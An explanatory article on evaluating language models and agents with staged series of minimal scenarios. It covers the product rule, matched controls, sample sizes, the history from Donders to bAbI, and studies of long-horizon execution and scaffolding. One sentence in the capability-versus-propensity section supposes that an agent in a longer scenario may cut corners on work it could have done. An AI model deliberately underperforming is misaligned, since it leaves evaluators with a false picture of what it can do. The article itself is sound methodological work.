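# Testing an AI capability by building up simplified scenarios one component at a time

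## What is a staged series of minimal scenarios, and how is it read?

A staged series is a set of test scenarios for an AI system, each differing from the one before it by a single component. It usually starts with a minimal scenario, the simplest one in which researchers can still test a particular ability or part of it. They then look at where performance changes as the scenarios grow, and by how much, to try to work out what the ability depends on. The method can be used on any system that can take a test, but it is now used mostly on language models (programs that produce text in response to text) and agents (language models that can also act through software tools).

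A component is anything researchers can add to or remove from a scenario. Some components are demands, which give the system more to do, such as planning a route or ignoring irrelevant text. Others are aids, which do part of the work for it, such as a ready-made plan or a memory store.

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) complained in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* that a single question from a school science exam can require deduction, common sense and working out whom a pronoun refers to. When a system gets the question wrong, nobody can tell which of these skills it lacked, so they tested the skills one at a time. A staged series also recombines the skills, adding one at a time, and most of the difficulty lies in interpreting the results.

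### An invented example

Suppose a company wants an agent to fetch goods in a simulated warehouse. This example and all its numbers are invented. A run counts as a success only if the agent meets every requirement of the stage.

| Stage | What the agent has to do | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up an item in an inventory table and name its shelf | 98% | |
| 2 | The same, and keep a count of the items handled so far | 90% | −8 |
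| 3 | The same, with an irrelevant message about the canteen menu to ignore | 88% | −2 |
| 4 | The same, and plan a route to the shelf on a map | 41% | −47 |
| Separate test | Plan a route to a given shelf, and nothing else | 85% | |

The last row shows that the agent plans routes quite well when it has nothing else to do. Without that row, a reader would naturally conclude that it cannot plan routes.

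How large a drop should the company have expected? The usual benchmark is the product rule. If a task needs all of its parts, and the parts succeed or fail independently of one another, then the success rate of the whole is the product of the success rates of the parts:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The agent manages the first three demands together in 88% of runs and route planning alone in 85%, so the rule predicts that it will manage all four in 0.88 × 0.85, or about 75%. The ordinary effect of adding a demand therefore accounts for about 13 of the 47 lost points, and the other 34 need an explanation.

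Independence is a strong assumption, and it is fair to ask whether its failure could account for the gap. The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, gives the exact condition: the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. For two parts A and B that either succeed or fail, this becomes

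P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if the parts tend to fail in the same runs. They often will. Take a batch of warehouses, half of them tiny, where both parts always succeed, and half of them huge, where each part succeeds half the time. Each part then averages 75%, and the product rule predicts 56% for the whole. The true figure is 62.5%, although within any one warehouse the parts are perfectly independent.

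Shared difficulty of this sort raises the success rate of the whole above the prediction, whereas the agent scored only 41%. A negative covariance would lower the rate, but not below 73%, because even if the two kinds of failure never occurred in the same run, they would spoil at most 12% plus 15% of runs. If they overlapped as much as possible, the whole would succeed 85% of the time. So as long as each part keeps the success rate it had on its own, the score has to be between 73% and 85%, and correlation between the failures can't explain the 41%.

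So a different assumption has failed, namely that adding a component doesn't change how the others work. Psychologists call this assumption pure insertion. Either one of the parts worked less well when combined with the other, or stage four contains something that neither of the two tests contained.

Several causes are possible. The map makes the prompt longer, and the agent may lose its count in any long prompt. Planning may interfere with counting in particular. That would be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one component depends on whether another is present. Stage four also requires the agent to carry a result from one part of the task to the next, because it must plan a route to a shelf it has just found itself, whereas in the separate test it was given the shelf. Or the fault may lie in the harness rather than the model. The harness is the software that gives the model its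 observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If it cuts answers off after 200 words, some correct routes will be scored as failures.

### Matched controls

A matched control is a scenario that reproduces the side effects of a new component without including the component itself. The company might run two here. In the first, the prompt includes the map but doesn't ask for a route. In the second, the prompt also contains a finished route that the agent only has to copy out, so the answer has the same length and format as in stage four. If the agent scores 87% and 85% on these controls, then a longer prompt, a longer answer and a word limit in the harness can explain very little of the loss. If it scored 45% on the second control instead, the company would learn that planning accounts for almost none of the loss.

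Scoring the parts of a run separately narrows down the source of failure further. Sternberg distinguishes a composite measure, to which several processes contribute, from a pure measure, which reflects only one. Success on the whole run is a composite measure. If the company rescores the stage-four runs and finds the route correct in 84% of them but the count correct in only 49%, the trouble is with counting while planning, and an engineer trying to improve the agent's route planning would be working on the wrong part.

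Researchers who study the human brain have long used such controls, because they often compare scans taken during different tasks. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a guide to one scanning technique, describes the standard design as a pair of conditions that use the same kind of input and the same response, such as a button press, and differ only in the thinking required. It also recommends using several control conditions, since each rules out a different explanation. But a control only matches what its designer thought to match. *An information theory account of cognitive control* points out that experimenters almost never measure the amount of information in the two conditions they compare, so a difference they credit to a special mental process may come from a difference in the amount of information. The copying control above has this weakness,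 because it matches the length of the answer, but copying a route involves far fewer decisions than finding one.

The 85% for route planning "alone" also reflects other skills, because no test measures only the skill it is named for. Psychologists use the Stroop task, in which people see the word RED in green ink and have to name the ink color, to measure how well someone suppresses an unwanted response. *On interpretation and task selection in studies on the effects of noise* points out that the task also depends on reading speed and access to vocabulary, so noise that disturbs performance may be acting on any of these. The agent's route test also requires reading the map's notation and writing moves in the correct format. If stage three shares some of those requirements, the product rule counts the same failures twice and its prediction is too low. Correcting for that would raise the prediction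 and widen the unexplained gap.

Another way to separate two parts is to change the amount of each, without adding or removing either. Sternberg's clearest example is an experiment on rats that Seth Roberts published in 1981. The rats pressed a lever for food that became available at a fixed time after a signal, and they pressed fastest at about that time. When Roberts moved the food from 20 seconds to 40, the moment of fastest pressing shifted by 20 seconds, while the top speed hardly changed (by −1.3 presses a minute, give or take 2.5). When he raised the share of trials with food from 20% to 80%, the top speed rose by 42 presses a minute and the timing moved by about one second. Each change had a clear effect on only one measure, which is good evidence for two separate processes. For the warehouse agent, the equivalent would be a larger map that hurts only the routes and a longer list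 of orders that hurts only the count. Sternberg cautions that concluding a measure was unaffected requires precise data, because a noisy experiment can miss a real effect.

### Adding demands, adding aids and removing components

The warehouse series adds demands to a bare scenario, which shows how many the agent can handle before it fails. But each stage keeps all the earlier demands, so the series only measures how route planning affects an agent that is already counting and ignoring a message.

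Researchers can also start with the full task and a failing agent, then add aids. If the harness kept the count for the agent and the success rate rose from 41% to 79%, the company would know that the agent already had most of the abilities the task requires.

Researchers can also remove components from the full task one at a time. Removing the canteen message from stage four might change nothing, while removing the count might raise success by 40 points, to 81%. Adding the count at stage two lowered success by only 8 points. The two figures measure different effects, because the stage-two task had no route to plan, so a report that gives only one of them as "the effect of counting" is misleading.

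Removing components one at a time can also miss causes of failure. If either of two components is enough to make the agent fail, removing only one of them leaves the score at its lowest, so both look harmless.

### Capability and propensity

All of this assumes the agent is trying. Capability is what a model can do when it is set up well and trying. Propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do without being told to. Instructing the warehouse agent to keep a count and then checking the count tests capability. Leaving out the instruction and seeing whether the agent keeps a count anyway tests propensity. The two results can differ greatly in the same model.

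How a series should be built depends on whether it tests capability or propensity. Clearer instructions and better tools make a capability test fairer, but they can undermine a propensity test, because an agent told to keep a count doesn't show whether it would have kept one on its own. Even in a capability series, a drop in performance between two stages may not reflect a lack of capability, since the longer scenario may lead the agent to cut corners on work it could have done.

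### The procedure

In order, a careful series goes like this.

1. State the whole task and the rule for scoring it. Without a definite end point there is no way to tell whether the series has left something out.

2. List the supposed components. The list is a guess about how the task breaks down, and the results can prove it wrong. In the warehouse, carrying the shelf number over from the look-up to the route planner was missing from the list.

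3. Set the floor and the ceiling. The floor is what a program without the ability would score: with four shelves, random guessing gets 25%. The ceiling is what a perfect solver would score, and it is sometimes below 100% because some of the test cases have no solution. Choukrani, Malek and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-BabyBench*, ran into this when they turned a set of grid-world puzzles into text for language models. They kept 16 of the original 19 levels, because under the new conditions the others could generate puzzles that nobody could solve. They then wrote a scripted expert that solves every puzzle in the remaining levels, which fixes the ceiling at 100%.

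4. Add one component and hold everything else still, including the wording of the prompt and the harness. Wording is less innocent than it seems. Choukrani and colleagues tried three ways of describing the same grid (as ordinary prose, as labelled bullet points and as structured data) and used the bullet points because models did better with them.

5. Run a matched control for the component.

6. Repeat the runs, at every stage and for every control.

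7. Compare the result with a prediction made beforehand. The prediction has to be on paper before the new stage runs, since almost any score looks reasonable once somebody has thought of a story for it. For stage four the company could have written down "75%, and between 73% and 85% if the parts keep their success rates", and then 41% would have been a plain refutation.

### How many runs are enough

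The sixth step tends to be the one cut back to fit the budget. With a true success rate near 50%, a score from 100 independent runs has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. The margin for a difference between two such stages is wider, about 14 points, because both scores vary by chance.

The number of runs that researchers need depends on the size of the step they hope to see. To tell a stage with 80% success from one with 70%, with the customary 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real (statisticians call this 80% power), the standard formula gives

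n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

runs per stage. The cost climbs steeply for smaller steps. The warehouse agent lost 2 points when the canteen message went in, from 90% to 88%. Confirming a loss of that size would take about 3,800 runs per stage. With 100 runs per stage the company should say that the message did no large harm and leave it there. The gap at stage four is another matter: 34 points, with a margin of about 13 either way even after allowing for the error in the prediction itself.

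A longer series also makes false alarms more likely. If no component has any effect, someone who tests ten steps for a change, each at a 5% risk of a false alarm, has roughly a 40% chance of at least one.

These figures apply to independent runs, but repeated runs of one test case are not independent evidence about a whole class of cases. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed records of 22 language models on 108 office-style tasks, with three runs for each pairing of model and task. The model succeeded all three times in 12.5% of the pairings, failed all three times in 65%, and had mixed results in the remaining 22.5%. Since more than a fifth of the pairings were mixed, a single run is a poor guide to whether a model can do a task. But most pairings gave the same result every time, so the company would learn much less about warehouses in general from a hundred runs in one warehouse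 than from one run in each of a hundred. It is better still to use the same hundred warehouses at every stage. Otherwise, one stage might happen to get more difficult warehouses, and the company could mistake their effect for that of a component.

Lee takes the mixed pairings as evidence that many failures come from unreliability in models that do have the capability. That seems right for those cases, but three failures in a row do not show that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

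### Why a whole can improve suddenly when its parts improve steadily

To see one consequence of the product rule, suppose a task has several equally hard parts, and each model in a series scores ten points higher on every part than the one before.

| Success on each part | Whole task, 4 parts | Whole task, 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% |
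| 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With ten parts, the first three improvements raise the score on the whole task from almost nothing to 11%, and the last two add the other 89 points. The parts improved at the same pace throughout, but someone who saw only the right-hand column might conclude that a new ability had appeared between the fourth model and the sixth.

A sudden rise in success on a whole task is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, at least until someone has tested the parts. Taking logarithms, which Sternberg also recommends, turns multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the whole task's success rate is the sum of the logarithms of the parts' success rates. This shows progress at the low end of the table that is hard to see in the raw percentages.

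At the low end, a score of zero can also mislead. If a model succeeds at each part of a ten-part task 60% of the time, it completes the whole task about six times in a thousand. A researcher who runs the task 100 times will probably see no successes, and could easily report that the model lacks an ability even though it succeeds at each part more than half the time.

### Where the method comes from

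The idea of learning about a process by adding a step to it is much older than AI. In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders set out to time human thought. He decided "to interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action" (quoted in translation in Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015, *Donders is dead*) and to see how much longer people took. In the first and simplest of his three tasks, a person pressed a button as soon as a light came on. In the second, there were two lights and the person responded to only one, which added the step of telling them apart. In the third, each light had its own button, which added the step of choosing a response. Subtracting the first time from the second was supposed to give the time needed to tell the lights apart, and subtracting the second from the third was supposed to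 give the time needed to choose.

Subtracting one task's time from another's did not always work. *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), a draft textbook chapter, reports that some later studies found people were faster at the third task than at the second, which is impossible if the third contains the second and something more. The chapter attributes this mainly to practice. People become expert at whatever they repeat, and it makes no sense to subtract an expert's time on one task from a novice's time on another. Donders also had doubts about his procedure, which he compared to entering a room by one of two doors, doing something there and leaving by a third. He said one should not expect the time between entering and leaving to be the same for both entrances.

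The subtraction assumes pure insertion, and Sternberg remarks that those who rely on this assumption usually leave it untested. He also shows that a simple staged series cannot test it. The effects of the separate steps always add up to the total effect, so checking that they do, as some researchers had proposed, reveals nothing about the assumption. In the warehouse example, the drops of 8, 2 and 47 points add up to the total drop of 57, from 98 to 41, and would have done so whatever was happening inside the agent. A real test needs at least one scenario from outside the sequence, such as the separate test of route planning that exposed the problem in the warehouse example.

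Brain scanning made the question more pressing, because researchers were subtracting one scan from another and attributing the difference to the added mental step. Karl Friston and colleagues criticised this practice in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They argued that pure insertion assumes the components of a task never interact, which is false for the brain. They proposed factorial designs, which test the components in combination and not only in one sequence. In their experiment on recognising an object and retrieving the sound of its name, name retrieval alone did not activate a certain region in the lower temporal lobe, but it strongly changed how that region responded to object recognition. A researcher who tested only name retrieval would have concluded that the region was not involved.

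Alexander and colleagues go further, arguing that subtraction fails in principle for brain signals because activity travels across the cortex in waves. Their argument depends on the physics of the recordings and has no obvious counterpart for success rates. Friston's objection applies unchanged to AI because it doesn't depend on anything specific to brains.

A second precedent comes from robotics, where people built up the machine rather than the test. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary carts, beginning with one sensor wired to one motor. With two sensors and two motors, the cart either swerves away from a light or charges at it, depending on whether the wires cross. An onlooker would readily call the first cowardly and the second aggressive. Braitenberg concluded that building up from simple parts is easier than guessing the parts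 from the behaviour, and that people who guess tend to imagine something too complicated. Testers of language models are in the onlooker's position, because they can add parts to the scenario but did not build the mechanism that produces the model's behaviour.

Rodney Brooks built real robots on a similar plan in the 1980s, organising them into levels of competence. The lowest level kept the robot from bumping into things, the next let it wander, and the next let it explore. He added each new level on top of lower ones that already worked, and he insisted on testing every level in the real world. He explained in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) that AI researchers often began with a simplified description of a problem, in which a chair was already labelled as something a person could stand on. He thought the hard part was working out from a messy scene that there was a chair and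 that standing on it would help. The researchers had done this themselves and left the program only a small search. Every minimal scenario risks removing the hard part in this way. The warehouse agent, for example, received its stock as a clean table, which a real warehouse would not provide.

In 2015, Weston and colleagues brought the step-by-step approach to language with a set of tests known as bAbI. They wrote a small simulation of people who walk between rooms and carry objects, with a vocabulary of about 150 words, and used it to generate twenty kinds of question. Borrowing a term from software testing, they wanted each kind to be a "leaf", a test of one skill that depended on the others as little as possible, with tests of combinations to follow. The first kind needs one fact ("Mary travelled to the office. Where is Mary?"). The second needs two ("John is in the playground. John picked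 up the football. Where is the football?"), and the third needs three. They also released the questions in Hindi and in a scrambled English that no human can read, which provides a matched control for outside knowledge of English. They reasoned that a system that learns only from the stories should do equally well on all three versions.

Even this careful set sometimes changes more than one thing at a time. In the stories for the first kind of question, people only move from place to place, while in those for the second they also pick things up and drop them. A system that did worse on the second kind might have had trouble combining two facts, or just trouble with the new events.

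Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues did something similar for agents that act. Their *BabyAI* (2018) presented 19 levels of a grid world with doors, keys, balls and boxes, where an agent follows instructions in a small, formally defined subset of English. They derived the levels from a list of basic competencies. *Mastering emergent language* (2019) notes that some levels require the same competencies, which made the platform convenient for training agents on easy levels before hard ones. The agents of the time needed hundreds of thousands of demonstrations to learn tasks that people find trivial.

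When Choukrani and colleagues adapted these levels for language models in 2025, they simplified them further by removing the need to explore. The original agent saw only a small area in front of it, while the language model receives a description of the whole grid, with the position of every object. The new version therefore drops "explore" from the subgoals of BabyAI's scripted expert. This makes for a cleaner test of planning, but it is also the kind of simplification Brooks had in mind, because a model can score perfectly without ever having to find a key.

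## Can one ability be isolated by giving the model everything else?

Choukrani and colleagues removed exploration from their puzzles by showing the model the whole grid. Researchers can go much further by supplying everything a task requires except one ability, in the hope that any remaining failure comes from that ability. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried this with execution, which they define as carrying out steps that somebody has already chosen. They distinguish it from planning, which is choosing and ordering the steps, and from knowledge, which is information about the steps and how to combine them.

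Language models that solve hard problems still fail at simple puzzles once the puzzles get long. Some researchers took these failures as evidence that the models cannot reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected instead that the models often had the right plan but made mistakes carrying it out.

### The running-sum task

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one of the words and has to look up the number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies to those two words are 88 and then 57.

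| Design choice | What it removes |
|---|---|
| The dictionary is in the prompt | The need to recall facts from training |
| Each turn names the word to look up | The need to plan |
| Short common words and small numbers | Most errors from the way models split text into chunks |
| New random numbers for every run | Memorised answers |
| A wide range of numbers | Most cases where one error happens to cancel another |
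| Worked examples in the prompt | Confusion about what a reply should look like |
| Replies that contain only the total | Written working, in the main experiment |

The dictionary replaces one demand with an easier one, because the model still has to find the right entry among 100 on every turn. The ban on writing out calculations also affects the scores. Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote "39 + 51 = 90" instead of just the total, and the researchers counted this as an error.

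### From step accuracy to task length

How long should a model last at such a task? If it gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the product rule gives

P(H steps without an error) = p × p × … × p = pᴴ

To find the length at which the model still succeeds with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

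H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success at 99% accuracy per step, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, H is about 693 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the 50% length about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point, so someone who watched only that test would think progress had nearly stopped, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

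The formula rests on three assumptions: accuracy is the same at every step, the steps are independent, and the model never repairs a mistake.

### How long the models lasted

The main experiment used two families of open models, Qwen3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4, 12 and 27 billion). Each model did 100 runs, answering without writing out its reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the share of error-free runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69. Falling below half by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of at most 95.5% per turn, so accuracy on the first turn predicted later accuracy poorly.

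Larger models lasted longer, even though knowing more gives them no advantage on the task. Sinha and colleagues didn't fit a scaling law to the trend because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

The researchers also tested the parts separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or add pairs of numbers, without keeping a total. When they received the numbers directly and only had to maintain the total, their accuracy declined slowly, but they did much better than on the full task. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is managing the running total.

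That conclusion seems a little too broad. If lookups almost never fail, then under the product rule, adding them to the running total should barely lower accuracy, but it lowered accuracy a lot. So the lookup and the total seem to interact, unless the long dictionary in the prompt lowers accuracy by itself. A matched control for that would have the model keep a total with an unused dictionary in the prompt.

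A later experiment on one of the same models also suggests that carrying a value forward is not hard in itself. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records. For each one, the model had to add two numbers, copy some text, report whether it had seen the record's code before, and increase a running count by one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and none in another 8,000 on a second machine. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines, with no clear effect on the adding and copying. The model could carry a value for hundreds of steps or lose it fairly soon, depending on what else was in the prompt.

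### When one error leads to another

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward did not by itself lower accuracy on later turns. They considered whether the growing conversation was making the model less reliable or the model was reacting to its own earlier mistakes.

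To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history had no errors, which is the effect of length. It fell further as they raised the share of errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much larger models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy also dropped when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

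The formula assumes that steps are independent, but self-conditioning makes a model less accurate after it makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 99% accuracy until its first error and 90% afterwards. After 69 steps, half the runs are still error-free, so average accuracy at step 70 is 94.5%. The formula converts that average into a length of 12 steps, when the true length is 69.

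The formula is too pessimistic here because errors cluster in the same runs, which is the positive covariance from the warehouse example. In the formula, p should be the accuracy of runs with no mistakes so far. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) make the same point in *The Deterministic Horizon* about their own bound on error-free runs, which holds however much one error raises the chance of another.

So self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because there are no earlier errors to react to. It makes further mistakes more likely, which matters most in tasks where an agent can still succeed after a few mistakes or can undo them. The first mistake must have another cause, such as the ordinary difficulty of a step or the length of the conversation. Serval found weak evidence that length contributes. Errors in recognising repeated codes became more frequent after step 200 even among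 steps with an error-free history, but that comparison rests on eight errors on one machine and seven on the other.

A model can also carry an old error forward without making new ones. When Serval secretly raised the count by 10, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs and never corrected it. Every later count would be correct under the turn-by-turn scoring of Sinha and colleagues, but every run would fail if scored on its final answer.

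### Steps that are harder than others

Self-conditioning is only one way for p to vary. Guo and colleagues propose that the error rate on each step rises steadily with the number of steps already taken. If it starts at 1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, the 50% length is about 28 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%. In their tests, GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles that needed 10 moves. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 47% of those that needed 30, but it solved 34%. These puzzles don't isolate execution, though, because the model also had to find the moves, and finding 30 may be harder than finding 10 for reasons unrelated to keeping track of them.

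When models are given the procedure, accuracy can appear to fall much more slowly than the formula predicts. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on following a complete list of arithmetic steps. Average accuracy was 63% with 5 steps and 20% with 95. A single model with 63% accuracy at 5 steps and a constant error rate per step would succeed about once in 6,500 attempts at 95 steps. The average stays higher at least partly because it includes both strong and weak models, and the strong ones still sometimes succeed at lengths where the weak ones no longer do. The averages therefore don't show any particular model's error rate. The experiment does show that the problem persisted after the 2025 models. Kimi-K2.5, the largest model tested, lost more than 55 percentage points of accuracy between the shortest and longest procedures.

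Some steps can also be much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution strategy for two puzzles and tested each move in a separate call, so that earlier mistakes could not interfere. In Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini had a low error rate on every move. In Checkers Jumping, most moves had almost no errors, but in the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed a few moves more than half the time. The hard moves differed between models.

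Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model fails at the same move every time. Checkers Jumping with 13 pieces a side takes 195 moves. A model that always gets the same move wrong and the rest right has an average accuracy of 99.5%, for which the formula predicts success in 37% of runs, but it never succeeds. Repeating each move and taking a vote doesn't help if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Voting works far better where errors are rare and scattered, and *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free Tower of Hanoi run of more than a million moves, with a separate call for each step.

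### Reasoning before answering

Written reasoning made a large difference in the running-sum task. When Qwen3 models ran in "thinking" mode, writing out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Simply asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have this effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to aim for a correct answer more than a likely continuation, or it may help that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. They also noticed that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. If the models were instead adding up all the words again from the beginning, then thinking made each step reliable but also let them avoid carrying a total from turn to turn, which the experiment was built to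 test.

The researchers then put many words into a single turn and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps. But the formula leaves out recovery from errors, and the test scored only the final total, so GPT-5 may have made more errors than that and corrected them. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that on several tasks that reward step-by-step work, thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models.

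The only direct rerun among the later work is an informal blog post, *AI Hedonic Treadmill*. It reports 500-step runs with reasoning, in which GLM-4 32B was fully correct 93% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 49%. Its author suspected a fault in the service that ran the models, so the ranking is unreliable.

Newer evidence weakens the claim that thinking cures self-conditioning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at a problem and told them to check each attempt before solving it. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On one set of competition problems, a single failed attempt lowered accuracy from 52% to 19% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 88% to 82% for GPT-5 and from 94% to 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect. Thinking may have protected these models less because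 they had to read and judge the wrong attempt, whereas the Qwen3 models could ignore their old totals.

Deleting a model's old reasoning can also hurt performance. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function for scrambling data, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to pass four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were correct (62%). Another 71 runs produced no answer, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 20%. When the researchers removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, the success rate fell sharply, and it did not recover when they put the same text in the visible replies. With another provider serving the same model, no run was correct. The results of an experiment that seems to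 measure a model's execution can therefore depend heavily on the harness.

### What a supplied plan takes away

Supplying the plan removes planning from the running-sum task, along with every way in which planning and execution can affect each other. The word on turn 50 is the same whatever the model answered on turn 49. An agent booking a flight, however, might misread a baggage rule and go on to compare the wrong flights, or it might notice that the prices make no sense and go back to check. An agent that makes its own plan can also choose steps it is good at, and its planning adds text to the conversation. In Serval's ledger, extra text was enough to make the count go wrong, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made models reason more briefly and check themselves less often.

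How much this matters depends on the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for agents, describes a study of well-defined data tasks in which agents that planned everything in advance, and replanned only when necessary, were as accurate as agents that planned before every step. In tasks like those, testing execution separately probably loses little. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), by contrast, agents had to follow links through a network of facts that was certain to contain the answer. Agents that chose the best-looking link at each step did rapidly worse as the paths got longer, which the paper attributes more to poor early choices than to length. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that agents can also go wrong between planning and execution, by departing from a good plan or faithfully following a bad one.

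These results don't contradict the running-sum experiment, which shows that execution errors alone can make a long task fail. That experiment can't show how often execution causes failure when an agent also has to plan. Sinha and colleagues looked for evidence of this in descriptions of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. However, one category they counted was overlong or illogical plans caused by earlier errors. In those cases execution interfered with planning, which can't happen when the researcher supplies the plan.

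Researchers could measure the interference with three versions of the flight-booking task. In the first, the agent plans and reliable software carries out the steps. In the second, the agent carries out a supplied plan. In the third, it does both. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time at planning alone and 80% at execution alone, the product rule predicts 72% for both. A score of 50% would mean combining the two causes many failures that the isolated tests miss. A score of 85% would suggest an agent with its own plan can catch some of its own mistakes.

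## What does it show when an aid turns failure into success?

Researchers can aid a model by supplying a plan, a solved step, a tidy description of the scene, or a record of what has happened so far. If the model fails alone and succeeds with the aid, that does not prove it lacked whatever the aid provided. Suppose a pupil can solve an equation once somebody has multiplied out the brackets. A teacher may respond by setting more exercises on brackets, but the pupil might have succeeded only because it was a second attempt, or because the equation was now shorter.

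### Solving part of the problem for the model

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic test for language models based on this kind of reasoning. The name stands for Scaffolded Task Design. In educational psychology, scaffolding is support that a teacher gradually withdraws as the learner improves.

A larger model, the "teacher", splits each benchmark problem into a few steps and solves them. It then writes versions of the problem with the first step already solved, the first two solved, and so on until only the last step is left. The model under test tries the original problem, and if it fails, it tries all the rewritten versions. The minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of solved steps at which it gets the right answer. A problem that the model solves unaided has k = 0, and one that it fails in every version has k = −1.

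An and colleagues illustrate this with a school arithmetic problem. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day?

| Version | Solved for the model | Left to do | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Add, subtract, multiply | Wrong |
| One step solved | Janet uses 7 eggs | Subtract, multiply | Wrong |
| Two steps solved | 9 eggs are left to sell | Multiply | $18, correct |

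Here k is 2. The researchers conclude that the model can multiply but can't combine subtraction with multiplication.

They tested six small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Granite and Llama families.

| Benchmark | Problems kept | Solved unaided |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,176 of 1,319 | 78–94% |
| ToT Arithmetic (dates and times) | 1,448 of 1,850 | 18–46% |
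| Math-Hard (competition problems) | 773 of 1,324 | 25–46% |

Help raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and by more on the two harder ones. The size of the effect is clearest in groups of ToT problems that share the same steps. On 65 scheduling problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 6% alone and another 89% with help. On 61 problems about converting and adding durations, it solved 67% alone and the rest with help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% of those 61 problems alone and another 31% with help, and failed the remaining 59% in every version.

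Such profiles can reveal differences between models with similar total scores. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both solve about 32% of ToT unaided, but the Qwen model failed 23% of the scheduling problems whatever help it received, compared with 8% for the Granite model.

### Does k find the weak step?

The steps of the egg problem form a chain, so each result makes the earlier ones unnecessary. Once you know that nine eggs are left to sell, you don't need to know that Janet used seven. A k of 2 could therefore mean that the model is bad at subtraction, that it misreads "the rest", or that it can do any one operation but not two in a row. Revealing steps in a fixed order can't show which of these is the cause. A later section discusses order in general.

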